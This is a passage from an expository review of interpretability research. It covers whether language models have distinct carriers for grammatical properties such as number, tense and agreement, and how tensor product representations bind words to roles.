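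The missing reference point is the position of subjects that have no number, like the clause in "that the men left is surprising". Researchers could measure where singular, plural and clausal subjects lie along the number directions. Singular and clausal subjects should coincide if the code is privative, marking only the plural, but singular subjects should have a separate position if the code is binary.

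They could then move singular subjects to this neutral position in sentences such as "the man near the cars". If the singular is only the absence of a mark, this should hardly change the verb Pythia-70m produces. If the model instead has a carrier for the singular, as the LSTM does, it should produce *are* more often.

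## Does each linguistic property have a carrier of its own?

Besides grammatical number, linguists describe tense, gender and clause type, as well as categories of meaning and conversation such as metaphor and politeness. Some of these properties have latents or neurons in a language model that respond to them selectively, but the match between linguistic properties and carriers is loose rather than one-to-one.

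### Searching for latents from a textbook list

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) searched all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B for latents matching 145 properties from linguistics textbooks, 99 for English and 46 for Chinese. It calls these latents "base vectors", although they don't form a basis.

For each property they collected 50 sentences that have it, and paired each one with an edited version that lacks it. Each edit was supposed to be as small as possible, preserve the meaning and leave the sentence grammatical. For the linking verb *be*, for example, "My grandmother was a nurse" became "My grandmother worked as a nurse". They wrote the first five pairs by hand, had language models produce the rest, and corrected the results. Some pairs still break the rules. One pair for suffixes that form verbs contrasts "He was able to stabilize the situation" with "He was able to stable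 the situation", so a latent that separates these two sentences might respond to the suffix or to the grammatical mistake.

A latent counts as "on" in a sentence if its strength reaches a threshold. Let $Z^+$ be 1 if the latent is on in the original sentence and 0 otherwise, and let $Z^-$ be the same for the edited version. Jing and colleagues compute two probabilities and combine them:

$$PS = P(Z^+ = 1 \mid Z^- = 0), \qquad PN = P(Z^- = 0 \mid Z^+ = 1),$$

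$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \cdot PS \cdot PN}{PS + PN}.$$

Suppose a latent is on in 40 of the 50 originals and in 5 of the edited versions, and that it is also on in the originals of those 5. Adding the property then turns the latent on in 35 of 45 cases ($PS \approx 0.78$), and removing it turns the latent off in 35 of 40 cases ($PN \approx 0.88$). The score is 0.82. A latent gets a low score if either probability is low.

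GPT-4o then looked at the ten highest-scoring latents and kept those that seemed to fit the property. Linguists reviewed 290 of its decisions and agreed with 279. The average scores of the selected latents ranged from 0.64 for Chinese morphology to 0.86 for Chinese syntax.

These scores come from changing the sentence, so they only show that a latent responds to a property. To test whether the model uses the latents, Jing and colleagues set them to 0 or to 10 while the model generated text, and asked GPT-4o whether the property had become less or more prominent. They repeated this with random latents from the same layer as a control. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the property's prominence changed as expected.

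| Property | Latents strengthened | Random control | Latents removed | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

Strengthening the latents had more effect than the control for all five properties. Removing them had a clear effect only for politeness. With 50 trials per property, chance often produces a gap of ten points, so the other four removal results are compatible with no effect. Strengthening can damage the text. When the researchers strengthened a past-tense latent, past-tense verbs became much more frequent, but the output was barely coherent.

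Jing and colleagues suggest that removal had little effect because several latents control the same property and compensate for one another. They tested this at layer 26, where simile and politeness each have four closely related latents. Changing more of them at once brought little improvement over the control, so if other latents compensate, they are probably in other layers or were missed by the search.

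To see which properties stand out at each layer, the researchers also ran 50 English sentences through the model and listed the ten properties whose latents were active most often and most strongly. Past tense, noun plurals and the passive were prominent in layers 0–2, relative clauses and other complex constructions in layers 3–8, questions, discourse markers and politeness in layers 9–16, and metaphor and other rhetorical devices in layers 17–31. The lists overlap, with metaphor also appearing in layers 3–8 and politeness also in layers 17–31. Morphology also persists after the early layers. The average peak strength of the English morphology latents rose from 0.03 at layer 0 to 1.89 at layer 30.

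### What a predefined list can show

A search of this kind can't establish that the model divides language the way textbooks do, because it only checks whether each property on the list has a matching latent. If the model relied on a category that linguists have never named, the search would miss it.

The search also picks the best candidates from many thousands of latents using only 50 sentence pairs, so some could score well by luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the past-tense latent, which was on in all 80 test sentences with the past tense and in none of the 320 with the suffixes *-er*, *-ing*, *-less* or *-ness*. But a latent can pass this test and still follow a different category, such as the ending *-ed*. One could separate the two by comparing irregular forms like *went*, which are past tense without the ending, with phrases like "will be opened", which have the ending but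 aren't past tense.

Another useful control would be to run the same procedure on invented categories, such as "a plural noun or a past-tense verb". If it found equally good latents for these, finding latents for textbook categories would be little evidence of how the model organizes language.

### Which properties explain the distances between vectors?

A probe starts from an activation vector and predicts a property. Metric-learning encoding models go in the opposite direction. They start from the properties of sentences and predict how far apart the sentences' vectors are. For two sentences $s_i$ and $s_j$, the simplest version predicts the squared distance

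$$\hat D_{ij}^2 = \sum_f w_f\, \mathbb{1}[f(s_i) \neq f(s_j)],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the sentences differ in property $f$ and 0 if they don't. The weights $w_f$ can't be negative, and the method fits them to the real distances. "He smiles" and "The boy smiled" differ in tense and in whether the subject is a pronoun. If these had weights of 1 and 4, the predicted squared distance would be 5, while "He smiles" and "He smiled" would be only 1 apart. The importance of a property is the loss in accuracy when its values are shuffled, with precautions for properties that tend to occur together.

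Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) applied this to BERT in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*. They represented each sentence by the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of its input. In a set of 522 short sentences, the most important property at every layer was clause type ("He smiles" against "Who smiles?"). Subject type came next, then tense, then the person of the subject ("He smiles" against "I smile"). The importance of tense peaked at layer 5 of 12, and person became significant only from layer 7. The order of the properties was the same in all 25 other versions of BERT they tested, which were trained from different random starts. In an untrained BERT, the importance of each property stayed almost constant from layer to layer.

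Probes could not have revealed this order, because a linear probe recovered each of the four properties perfectly from every layer. The distances show which properties separate the sentences most and how the properties are arranged. In a larger set with relative clauses, the vectors at layer 7 formed two groups, one for singular subjects and one for plural. Each group was divided by where the relative clause was attached, and then again by the verb.

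The method can also predict the activations of one neuron at a time. At layer 5, four groups of neurons each had one dominant property: clause type, subject type, whether the subject was animate, or tense. In each group, the dominant property was about ten times as important as any other. So at this layer, tense has a group of neurons mostly to itself. From layer 6 on, only clause type still had its own group.

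A large distance between vectors is not evidence that the model uses the property that separates them. Jalouzot and colleagues argue that widely separated vectors are likely to affect later layers differently, but they did not alter any vectors to check. A property could also move the vector only slightly and still determine which verb the model produces.

Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, concede that a small mechanism could compute a property perfectly without much effect on the distances between a whole layer's representations. In the paper's 2026 revision, they compared 43 models with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. In many of them, the type of relative clause and its place of attachment mattered most in the middle layers. Models were most alike in how much each property mattered when they had close release dates or came from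 the same family, while architecture made little difference. For example, layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B, a transformer, was more similar to a layer of Mamba-790M, which has a different architecture, than to a layer of Qwen3-4B, another transformer.

This method, too, can weigh only the properties that researchers list, as the paper acknowledges. But it indicates how much the list leaves out. In the middle layers, where the fit was best, the rank correlation between predicted and real distances was 0.5 to 0.7. The twelve listed properties therefore explain a good part of the arrangement but far from all of it, even though the researchers built the artificial sentences from those properties.

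### Do languages share carriers?

French, Russian and English all have plurals, so a multilingual model could use one carrier for all three or a separate one for each. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, compared 23 languages in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and in Aya-23-8B, which was designed for those languages. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each model. For each combination of language and property, they trained a probe and found the 32 latents that most influenced its output.

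They then measured the overlap between these lists by dividing the number of latents in both lists by the number in either. The overlap reached about 50%, which means that about two thirds of each list was shared, since two lists of 32 with 21 latents in common score $21/43 \approx 0.49$. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The results were similar for both models, which suggests that languages can share latents even when the training data isn't balanced across languages.

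The probes depended heavily on the shared latents. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every latent that appeared in the lists of at least two languages, average accuracy for Llama fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these latents lowered it to 64%, so a small set accounted for most of the drop.

It can be hard to tell what such a latent represents. For example, the word for "moon" is feminine in French and masculine in German, so a shared gender latent can't simply follow a noun's meaning. It might follow the gender a word has in its own language, or the sex of the people mentioned, on which languages mostly agree. We can't tell which from the amount of overlap. There may also be less sharing than the overlap suggests, because the dictionary was trained mainly on English text and may have few latents specific to Turkish or Hebrew. The researchers did check, however,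 that it reconstructed other languages well.

A latent that affects a probe may not affect the model's output, so Brinkmann and colleagues also intervened on latents while Llama was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing a single latent was often enough to change the tense, number or gender of the translation, and it rarely affected the other two properties. The intervention did not work for every property, and they had to tune its strength separately for each property and language, often to values far above normal. Some latents with a strong effect on the probe had no comparable effect on what the model wrote.

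Properties also share latents. Two grammatical values shared 13.9% of their multilingual latents on average, while singular and masculine shared 40.6%. Many languages express these two together, as in the French pronoun *il*, so the model may have learned a carrier for the combination.

Jing and colleagues found a different pattern for Chinese and English, which shared more latents for meaning and conversation than for morphology and syntax. This may be because Chinese has very little inflection. Only two of the 24 properties they compared were morphological.

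### Do different constructions share units?

In "the men are", "these men" and "the men hurt themselves", one word has to match another in number, and linguists treat all three as agreement. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested whether language models also process them alike. They used a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences for each of 67 constructions, which linguists had sorted into 12 categories. In seven models, they compared the size of each coordinate of the residual stream after the two kinds of sentence, and selected the 1% of coordinates, or units, that differed most. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers of 1,600 coordinates each, that is 768 units.

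The selection was stable. Repeating it on two halves of the sentences for one construction gave 63% to 95% of the same units, compared with 1% for random choices. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, against 1.68 for random units. The effect ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma.

Agreement stood out when they compared constructions:

| Category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
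|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun agreement | 68.91% | 10.10% |
| Subject and verb agreement | 40.29% | 9.47% |
| Agreement of pronouns such as *themselves* | 23.10% | 7.78% |
| Quantifiers | 2.14% | 3.02% |
| Irregular forms | 4.32% | 5.65% |

The three types of agreement also shared more units with one another (15% to 23%) than with constructions that don't involve agreement (6% to 8%). Two constructions with quantifiers, however, shared no more units with each other than with the rest of the grammar. Because not every textbook category shows this overlap, finding it for agreement is more informative. No unit in any model was on the list for all 67 constructions, so there was no sign of a general syntax unit.

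The method selects these units because they respond differently to *men are* and *men is*, so they reflect whether the words match. They are not carriers of number in the usual sense, since a carrier of plural should respond to *men* whichever verb follows. Some of them may react to any strange sentence. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, leaving the grammar intact, the units that reacted had a 13.33% overlap with the agreement units. That is close to the overlap between different types of agreement, and higher than the overlap between agreement and other constructions.

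The researchers repeated the analysis for Russian and Chinese in Gemma. The Russian results resemble the English ones, but I would not say the same of the Chinese results.

Chinese puts a classifier between a numeral and its noun, and the choice depends on the noun's meaning. The units for this kind of agreement overlapped only 0.54% with those for the other agreement types, less than their 2.13% overlap with those for unrelated constructions.

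Agreement units overlapped by 9.99% on average between English and Russian and by 2.22% between English and Chinese. In a comparison of subject-verb agreement across 57 languages, those with similar syntax tended to share more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46 over 1,586 pairs. In a wider set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 71.84% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech to 0% between Tamil and Breton.

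### Is grammar near-symbolic?

Boleda's position paper *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) offers a hypothesis about which properties should have distinct carriers. She argues that models encode much of grammar in a nearly discrete way and conceptual meaning more diffusely, because language itself is like this. For example, a verb either agrees with its subject or doesn't, while the choice between *fast* and *swift* follows no exact rule. Neural networks can encode information in both ways because their nonlinear functions respond gradually to some inputs and almost like a switch to others.

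She uses "near-symbolic" to mean that a small part of the network, such as a neuron or an attention head, has a causal role in encoding or processing a single linguistic construct. One of her examples is a neuron in the translation system that Bau and colleagues studied. Changing that neuron turned the Spanish translation of "the interested parties" from the feminine *las partes interesadas* into the masculine *los partidos interesados*. The noun changed too, since *partidos* are political parties, so even this neuron affected more than grammar.

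Some of the other results support Boleda's hypothesis. BERT has neurons at layer 5 that are selective for tense or clause type, and a single latent in Llama can change the tense of a translation. The agreement units offer weaker support, since removing hundreds of them usually lowered a model's accuracy by only a few points. Boleda accepts that networks have backups, and her definition doesn't require a carrier to be the only one. This makes the hypothesis more realistic but also harder to refute.

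Researchers have hardly tested her contrast between grammar and meaning. The closest evidence comes from Jing and colleagues, and it is mixed. Their latents scored highest for syntax (0.82 in English), as she would expect, but lowest for morphology (0.75), with semantics (0.78) and pragmatics (0.79) in between. Syntax also scored highest and morphology lowest in Chinese. Politeness was the only property that clearly weakened when they removed its latents. But politeness and simile often come with obvious markers, such as *please* and *like*, so they may be among the most discrete parts of meaning. A fairer test would compare how many latents one has to change to switch a model from *fast* to *swift* and from *is* to *are*.

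The result would also depend on what counts as a small part of the network. A concept can be spread over hundreds of neurons and still lie along one direction. In one of Jing and colleagues' examples, a latent for "apple" became active at a pronoun that referred to an apple. If a latent counts as a small part, word meanings can look near-symbolic too, and the contrast with grammar may disappear. Boleda allows for units of different sizes and admits that her definition is fuzzy.

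The table lists the ways properties and carriers can correspond. Which row a property belongs in may depend on the layer and on whether researchers count neurons or latents.

| Mapping | Documented case |
|---|---|
| One property, one carrier | No clear case. Jing and colleagues found a highly selective past-tense latent, but removing past-tense latents had little effect. |
| One property, several carriers | Jing and colleagues found four latents each for simile and politeness in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. |
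| Several properties, one carrier | Brinkmann and colleagues found that singular and masculine share 40.6% of their multilingual latents. |
| A category with no carrier of its own | Kryvosheieva and colleagues found units for individual constructions with quantifiers, but none that unite them as a category. |

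## Can a sum of features represent who did what to whom?

A list of the properties in a sentence is incomplete unless it records which word each property belongs to. After "The boys that the mother", Pythia-70m can mistakenly apply the number of *boys* to the verb that should agree with *mother*. Meaning also depends on which word has which role. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words and differ only in which animal chases the other.

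Suppose a network represents a sentence as the plain sum of its word vectors. If *cats* is (1, 2), *dogs* is (3, 1) and *chase* is (0, 1), then *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* both have the vector (4, 4), because the order of addition doesn't matter. In cognitive science, keeping track of what goes with what is called the binding problem. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) illustrates it with a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result whichever animal is on top.

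A transformer avoids part of the problem by keeping a separate vector for every token. But attention often has to combine information about several words in one vector, where the same problem arises.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn against Smolensky

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this kind of problem to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. They observed that thought and language are systematic, in that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A symbol system explains this easily, because both sentences have the same parts and the same rules combine them. But nothing in the design of a network with one unit for each whole thought would prevent it from having the first thought without the second.

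Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a neural network doesn't explain systematicity if its representations have no parts. If the representations do have parts, and the network's operations depend on those parts, then in their view the network is just one way of building a symbol system, and the symbolic theory explains systematicity.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that vectors can have parts too. In 1987 he presented a method for building symbol structures out of vectors, and in 1990 he published a longer account. He also suggested that networks might someday learn such representations themselves, although the learning methods of the time seemed too weak.

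### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky's method, the tensor product representation, divides a structure into fillers and roles. The fillers are its elements, such as words, and the roles are the positions they occupy, such as subject and object. Each filler and each role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other, which gives a table of numbers. The sum of these tables represents the whole structure.

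Let *cats* be (1, 2) and *dogs* (3, 1) as before, and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). We can leave out the verb, since it is the same in both sentences. Binding *cats* to the subject role gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\2 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we bind *dogs* to the object role and add the result, "cats chase dogs" becomes

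$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\2 & 2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3 & -3\\1 & -1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\3 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For "dogs chase cats", the sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 3\\1 & 1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\2 & -2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\3 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column is (4, 3) in both cases, the sum of the two nouns' vectors. The second column is the subject's vector minus the object's, so it changes sign when the animals swap roles.

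To recover the subject, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The vector (0.5, 0.5) meets both conditions. Multiplying the first table by it gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\3 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},$$

which is *cats*. The same step on the second table gives (3, 1), which is *dogs*. This operation is called unbinding. It is exact as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, so two dimensions have room for only two roles, and a separate role for the verb would require a third.

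The table for "cats as subject", written as a list, is (1, 1, 2, 2), which is a direction in a four-dimensional space. Each number is a coordinate of *cats* times a coordinate of the subject role, so this direction is a product of two vectors. Binding every possible filler to the subject role gives a plane, so the role has no single direction in this space. Binding *cats* to every possible role gives another plane, and the two planes meet along the direction for "cats as subject".

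These tables are often larger than a network's activation vectors, so researchers add a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that turn the table into a vector of the right size:

$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}\Big) + b.$$

Here $f_i$ is a filler, $r_i$ is its role, and vec writes the table as a list.

### Do trained networks have this structure?

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Smolensky look for this structure in ordinary networks, which are not designed to use tensor products. Using a method called DISCOVER, they first decide which fillers and roles each input contains. They then fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ so that the formula reproduces the network's activation vectors as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the formula's output and check whether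 the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

They began with small networks that had learned to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The most successful roles gave a letter's position from both ends of the list, such as second from the left and third from the right. With these roles, the networks' average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and architecture, and 97.3% in the other. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, worked badly.

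A scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles, but it did worse than the scheme based on position, which had 21, so having more numbers to adjust doesn't by itself produce a good fit. The fit also depended on the task. When the networks had learned to sort letters alphabetically, which made the input order irrelevant, giving every letter the same role worked reasonably well.

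In language models, McCoy and colleagues first studied the period at the end of a sentence, because it is the first token that can hold information about the whole sentence. They took the period's vectors from seven models, including GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct sentences from these vectors. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, both with the real vectors and with the vectors given by the formula.

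These simple sentences can't show that the models use a subject role, because the subject is always the second word and a role for "second word" would work equally well. On sentences with more varied structures, roles based on a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence fitted much better than syntactic roles, even when the researchers trained the decoder to produce a parse tree instead of the sentence. The vector at the period therefore seems to store mainly word order, from which one could work out who did what to whom.

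The decoder did better on these varied sentences with the formula's vectors than with the real ones, even though the researchers had trained it on the real ones. For GPT-OSS-20b's middle layer, its accuracy was 71% with the real vectors and 96% with the formula's. McCoy and colleagues think the real vectors follow the formula only approximately, and that the formula removes the noise. They take this as support for Smolensky's view that neural networks approach symbol systems without ever exactly becoming them.

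The decoder's success doesn't show that the language models use this structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-OSS's own vectors while the model worked on problems in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They did this in every layer, at every token whose vector varied between inputs. The three language tasks were making active sentences passive, putting past-tense sentences into the present, and turning statements into questions.

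The best roles for GPT-OSS combined a word's position with the position of the token whose vector contains information about that word. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at *poet* contains *spy* in a role that means roughly "the subject noun, as represented at the object noun". With these roles, average accuracy on each of the six tasks was within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal accuracy. Roles based on the assumption that each vector holds only its own word worked less well, so the vectors seem to combine information about several words.

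### Moving an adjective

If the formula is right, we can move a word to another position by subtracting one binding and adding another. To move *polite* from the object to the subject, we compute

$$h' = h - W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{polite}}\, r_{\text{object adj.}}^{\top}) + W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_{\text{polite}}\, r_{\text{subject adj.}}^{\top}).$$

McCoy and colleagues made this change while GPT-OSS was putting "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. If the edit works, the model responds as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such edits worked 98.0% of the time for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. In one example with a relative clause, the model also changed a verb from singular to plural to agree with its new subject. Across 31 kinds of edits in all four domains, the average success rate was 90.3%.

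Under the formula, the vectors of later tokens also contain the adjective, so the researchers edited those too. When they edited only the word's own token, replacing one word with another worked almost as reliably, but moving a word to another position worked much less often. This suggests that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at the word's own token and spreads information about its position over many tokens.

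The edits might have changed only the word order, not anything like a subject role. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two places in the word order but different grammatical positions. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving *popular* to *librarian* takes it from the subject phrase to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move takes it from the object's main noun to a noun in the phrase that modifies it. In both cases, *popular* goes from being the fifth word to the eighth.

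If only word order mattered, each edit should also work on the other sentence. The edits succeeded at least 94% of the time on the intended sentence, and the move from the subject phrase to the object always succeeded. On the other sentence, they succeeded at most 7% of the time when the sentences had prepositional phrases, but up to 61% of the time when they had relative clauses. The edits therefore depend on grammatical structure, but word order may explain part of their success with relative clauses.

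In these tests the researchers chose the roles themselves and generated the sentences from templates. A successful fit doesn't show that the model uses every distinction in the chosen roles. For example, roles that give each item's position from both ends will fit a network that only encodes position from the left, because they include that information. An earlier version of DISCOVER, from 2020, could learn the roles itself, but McCoy and colleagues haven't yet applied this approach to large language models.

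### One formula behind several methods

Zhang and McCoy applied the same formula to other networks and asked whether it explains why several common interpretability methods work. They first fitted it to recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers. When the formula's vectors replaced the networks' own, the networks gave the right answer 99.97% of the time on average. The formula explained 94% of the variance in the vectors on average. It explained only 83% for one network that still made no mistakes, so some of the variation evidently doesn't affect the output.

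The formula fit language models less well. For sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", it explained 71% of the variance at the period in Qwen3-8B, 64% in OLMo-2-13B and 74% in GPT-OSS-20B. In models designed to produce one vector for a whole sentence, it explained 90% to 94%. The sentences differ only in their subject, verb and object, so the unexplained part presumably depends on particular combinations of words. A model might represent something about an actor seeing a chef that isn't the sum of what it represents about each word.

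**Analogies.** Researchers have long known that the vector for *king* minus the one for *man* plus the one for *woman* comes close to the one for *queen*. The formula predicts a similar pattern for sentences. Changing the subject from *doctor* to *lawyer* should always add the vector

$$W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_{\text{lawyer}} - f_{\text{doctor}})\, r_{\text{subject}}^{\top}\big),$$

whatever the verb and the object are, because everything else cancels. Zhang and McCoy calculated such differences from the formula. They identified the right sentence at least as often with these as with differences between real vectors.

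A linear probe for the subject can do the same job as unbinding. We can approximately reverse $W$, unbind the subject role, and compare the result with every noun's filler vector. All three steps are linear, so a single matrix can do them together. On Qwen3-8B, a probe built this way identified the subject 99.70% of the time, compared with 99.93% for a trained probe. On ModernBERT, one of the sentence models, the constructed probe scored 89.61% and the trained probe 99.26%.

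Both kinds of probe did badly on a recurrent network that reversed its input, identifying the first number less than 60% of the time. Yet the network was almost always right when it used the formula's vectors. So a vector can be close to a sum of bindings even when a linear probe can't read all of them. This illustrates Garg and colleagues' distinction between linear representation and linear accessibility.

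**Sparse autoencoders.** Zhang and McCoy also used the formula to build an autoencoder with one latent for each pair of a word and a role, such as "linguist as subject". In most models, these latents almost perfectly distinguished sentences that contained their pair from those that didn't. An ordinary autoencoder's dictionary would list "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object" as separate entries, although the formula uses the same vector for *linguist* in both.

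In activation patching, researchers copy a vector from one prompt into another to see whether the output changes. Zhang and McCoy calculated the replacement vectors from the formula instead of copying them. The effects across layers and tokens correlated with those of ordinary patching at more than 0.999.

### Could each pair have a vector of its own?

A defender of plain sums can reply that "cats as subject" is just another concept with its own vector:

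$$h = e(\text{cats as subject}) + e(\text{chase as verb}) + e(\text{dogs as object}).$$

This distinguishes the two sentences without multiplying anything. It also predicts the same analogies, since replacing "doctor as subject" with "lawyer as subject" still adds a constant vector. Probes, autoencoders and patching could work for the same reason. The tensor product also requires "cats as subject" and "cats as object" to be built from the same vector for *cats*.

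A good fit doesn't establish this extra claim. Zhang and McCoy's sentences use 82 words and three roles, and their formula has at least 128 dimensions for the words and four for the roles. That is enough for all the filler vectors to be linearly independent of one another, and for the role vectors to be as well. The matrix $W$ can then turn each pair into any vector, so the formula would fit just as well if the model's vectors for different pairs were unrelated. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that DISCOVER can find solutions of this kind.

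Both papers answer that a model would need too many separate vectors. With 50,000 words and 100 positions, there are five million possible pairs, but only 50,100 fillers and roles. I don't think storage makes this argument decisive, because by Garg and colleagues' logarithmic estimate, five million features would need only about 40% more dimensions than 50,100. Learning would be the harder problem, because the model would have to learn each pair separately, including the rare ones. Neither problem is serious for the 159 pairs in Zhang and McCoy's sentences.

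The better reply comes from an experiment by McCoy and colleagues. They fitted the formula without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on inputs that contained them. The network itself had been trained on these pairs. If its vector for "C in third place" were unrelated to its other vectors for C, the formula would have no basis for predicting it.

They compared the results with a demanding baseline, a guesser who knows which letters are in the list and can place all of them except those in unseen pairs. With three unseen pairs, the guesser must put three letters into three empty places, and a random guess is right one time in six. For $n$ unseen pairs, the chance is $1/n!$. When inputs contained several unseen pairs, DISCOVER clearly beat this baseline for the period vectors of all seven language models and for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. It did not clearly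 beat the baseline for arithmetic in GPT-OSS or for a small transformer that interleaved letters.

McCoy and colleagues found that adding a penalty favouring simpler solutions helped. This makes sense because a formula with enough room for unrelated vectors can fit the known pairs in many ways, which can give different predictions for unseen pairs. As a check, they applied the method to artificial models whose structure they knew. The method generalized to new pairs when the model combined words and roles systematically, and failed when the model did not.

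Zhang and McCoy ran a similar test on lists of numbers, and accuracy on lists containing unseen pairs ranged from 82.3% to 100%. Their result is weaker evidence because a test list could contain just one unseen pair. In that case, the remaining number can go in only one place, and the demanding baseline is already 100%.

The tests with several unseen pairs are the best evidence that the models use products. They don't rule out that a model also has separate vectors for some common pairs.

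They also answer Fodor and Pylyshyn only in part. The language models had presumably read many sentences with *scientist* as the subject, even if DISCOVER hadn't. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen in which networks that had seen *hedgehog* only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. Perhaps networks develop systematic representations only for combinations they see in training. That wouldn't explain what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know, which is why a mind that can think one thought *must* be able to think the other.

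### Other ways to bind

Multiplying by role vectors is not the only way to preserve order. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a method that multiplies each word by a matrix for its position and then adds the results:

$$r = Ax + By.$$

If $A$ stands for subject and $B$ for object, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" generally get different vectors. This method is closely related to the tensor product, because once $W$ is chosen, binding a word to a role is equivalent to multiplying the word's vector by a matrix that depends only on the role. McCoy and colleagues note that their formula covers all the major schemes in this family, so a successful fit doesn't show which scheme a network uses.

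A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors could find two latents for every concept, one along $Av$ and another along $Bv$. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. If a model binds words in this way, the autoencoder might find one latent for plural subjects and another for plural objects, which is another possible reason for finding several plural latents. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that finding a single matrix that turns one set of latents into the other would be strong evidence of echoes.

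A network could also encode the relation between two words across their vectors instead of in a single vector. In BERT, after a suitable linear transformation, the squared distance between two words' vectors is roughly the number of steps between the words in a parse tree. But these distances alone can't distinguish subject from object in "cats chase dogs", because both nouns are one step from the verb.

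Another scheme uses identity vectors, which link two words without describing either of them. Wattenberg and Viégas report that Feng and Steinhardt found evidence for this in language models. In "the cat is black and the dog is white", the vectors for *cat* and *black* would contain nearly the same identifier, and those for *dog* and *white* would contain another. In symbols, two tokens belong together if

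$$A_{\text{id}}\, t_i \approx A_{\text{id}}\, t_j.$$

The identifiers only need to be similar for words that belong together and far apart for other words, so the identifier for *cat* could be different in every text. A probe for a grammatical property might therefore find nothing, and a sparse autoencoder might find no stable direction. The identifiers would still carry information about which words belong together, but they wouldn't correspond to any property of *cat* or *black*.

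## What does the distinction assume about meaning?

A researcher who calls a direction "the plural direction" makes a claim about what it means, and so assumes that something determines its meaning. Researchers often also assume that meaning divides into discrete properties, that a direction means the same thing in every context, and that everything a model has learned is encoded in some carrier, such as a direction. These assumptions are separate, and some are much easier to defend than others.

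### What fixes the meaning of a direction?

Suppose a latent is active on *women*, *farmers* and *citizens*, but not on *woman* or *balloons*. The obvious label is "plural noun for humans". Williams and colleagues point out that such labels depend on a theory of content, which explains what makes something inside a system represent cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things. What a latent represents might depend on its relation to the model's inputs, outputs, training examples or other internal items, and these options give different answers for this latent.

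**Causes.** On a causal account, the latent represents whatever reliably makes it active. The nouns that activate it fit the obvious label, but they can also all come before *who*, and they usually refer to groups of people. In ordinary text these conditions nearly always hold together, so we can't tell from the causes which one the latent represents. Unusual words such as *crowd*, a singular noun that refers to many people, can separate some of them. Interventions can have the same problem. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that repeatedly finding and removing probe directions, as in the experiments on BERT, doesn't distinguish the intended content from other content that accompanies it.

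Another approach defines the latent's content by its function, meaning what the rest of the model does with it. If the latent's only effect is to make plural verbs more likely, its content is just "plural". The restriction to humans then describes where the latent works, not what it represents, much as a smoke alarm in a kitchen represents smoke and not kitchen smoke. If the latent also raises the probability of *who* relative to *which*, being human is part of its content.

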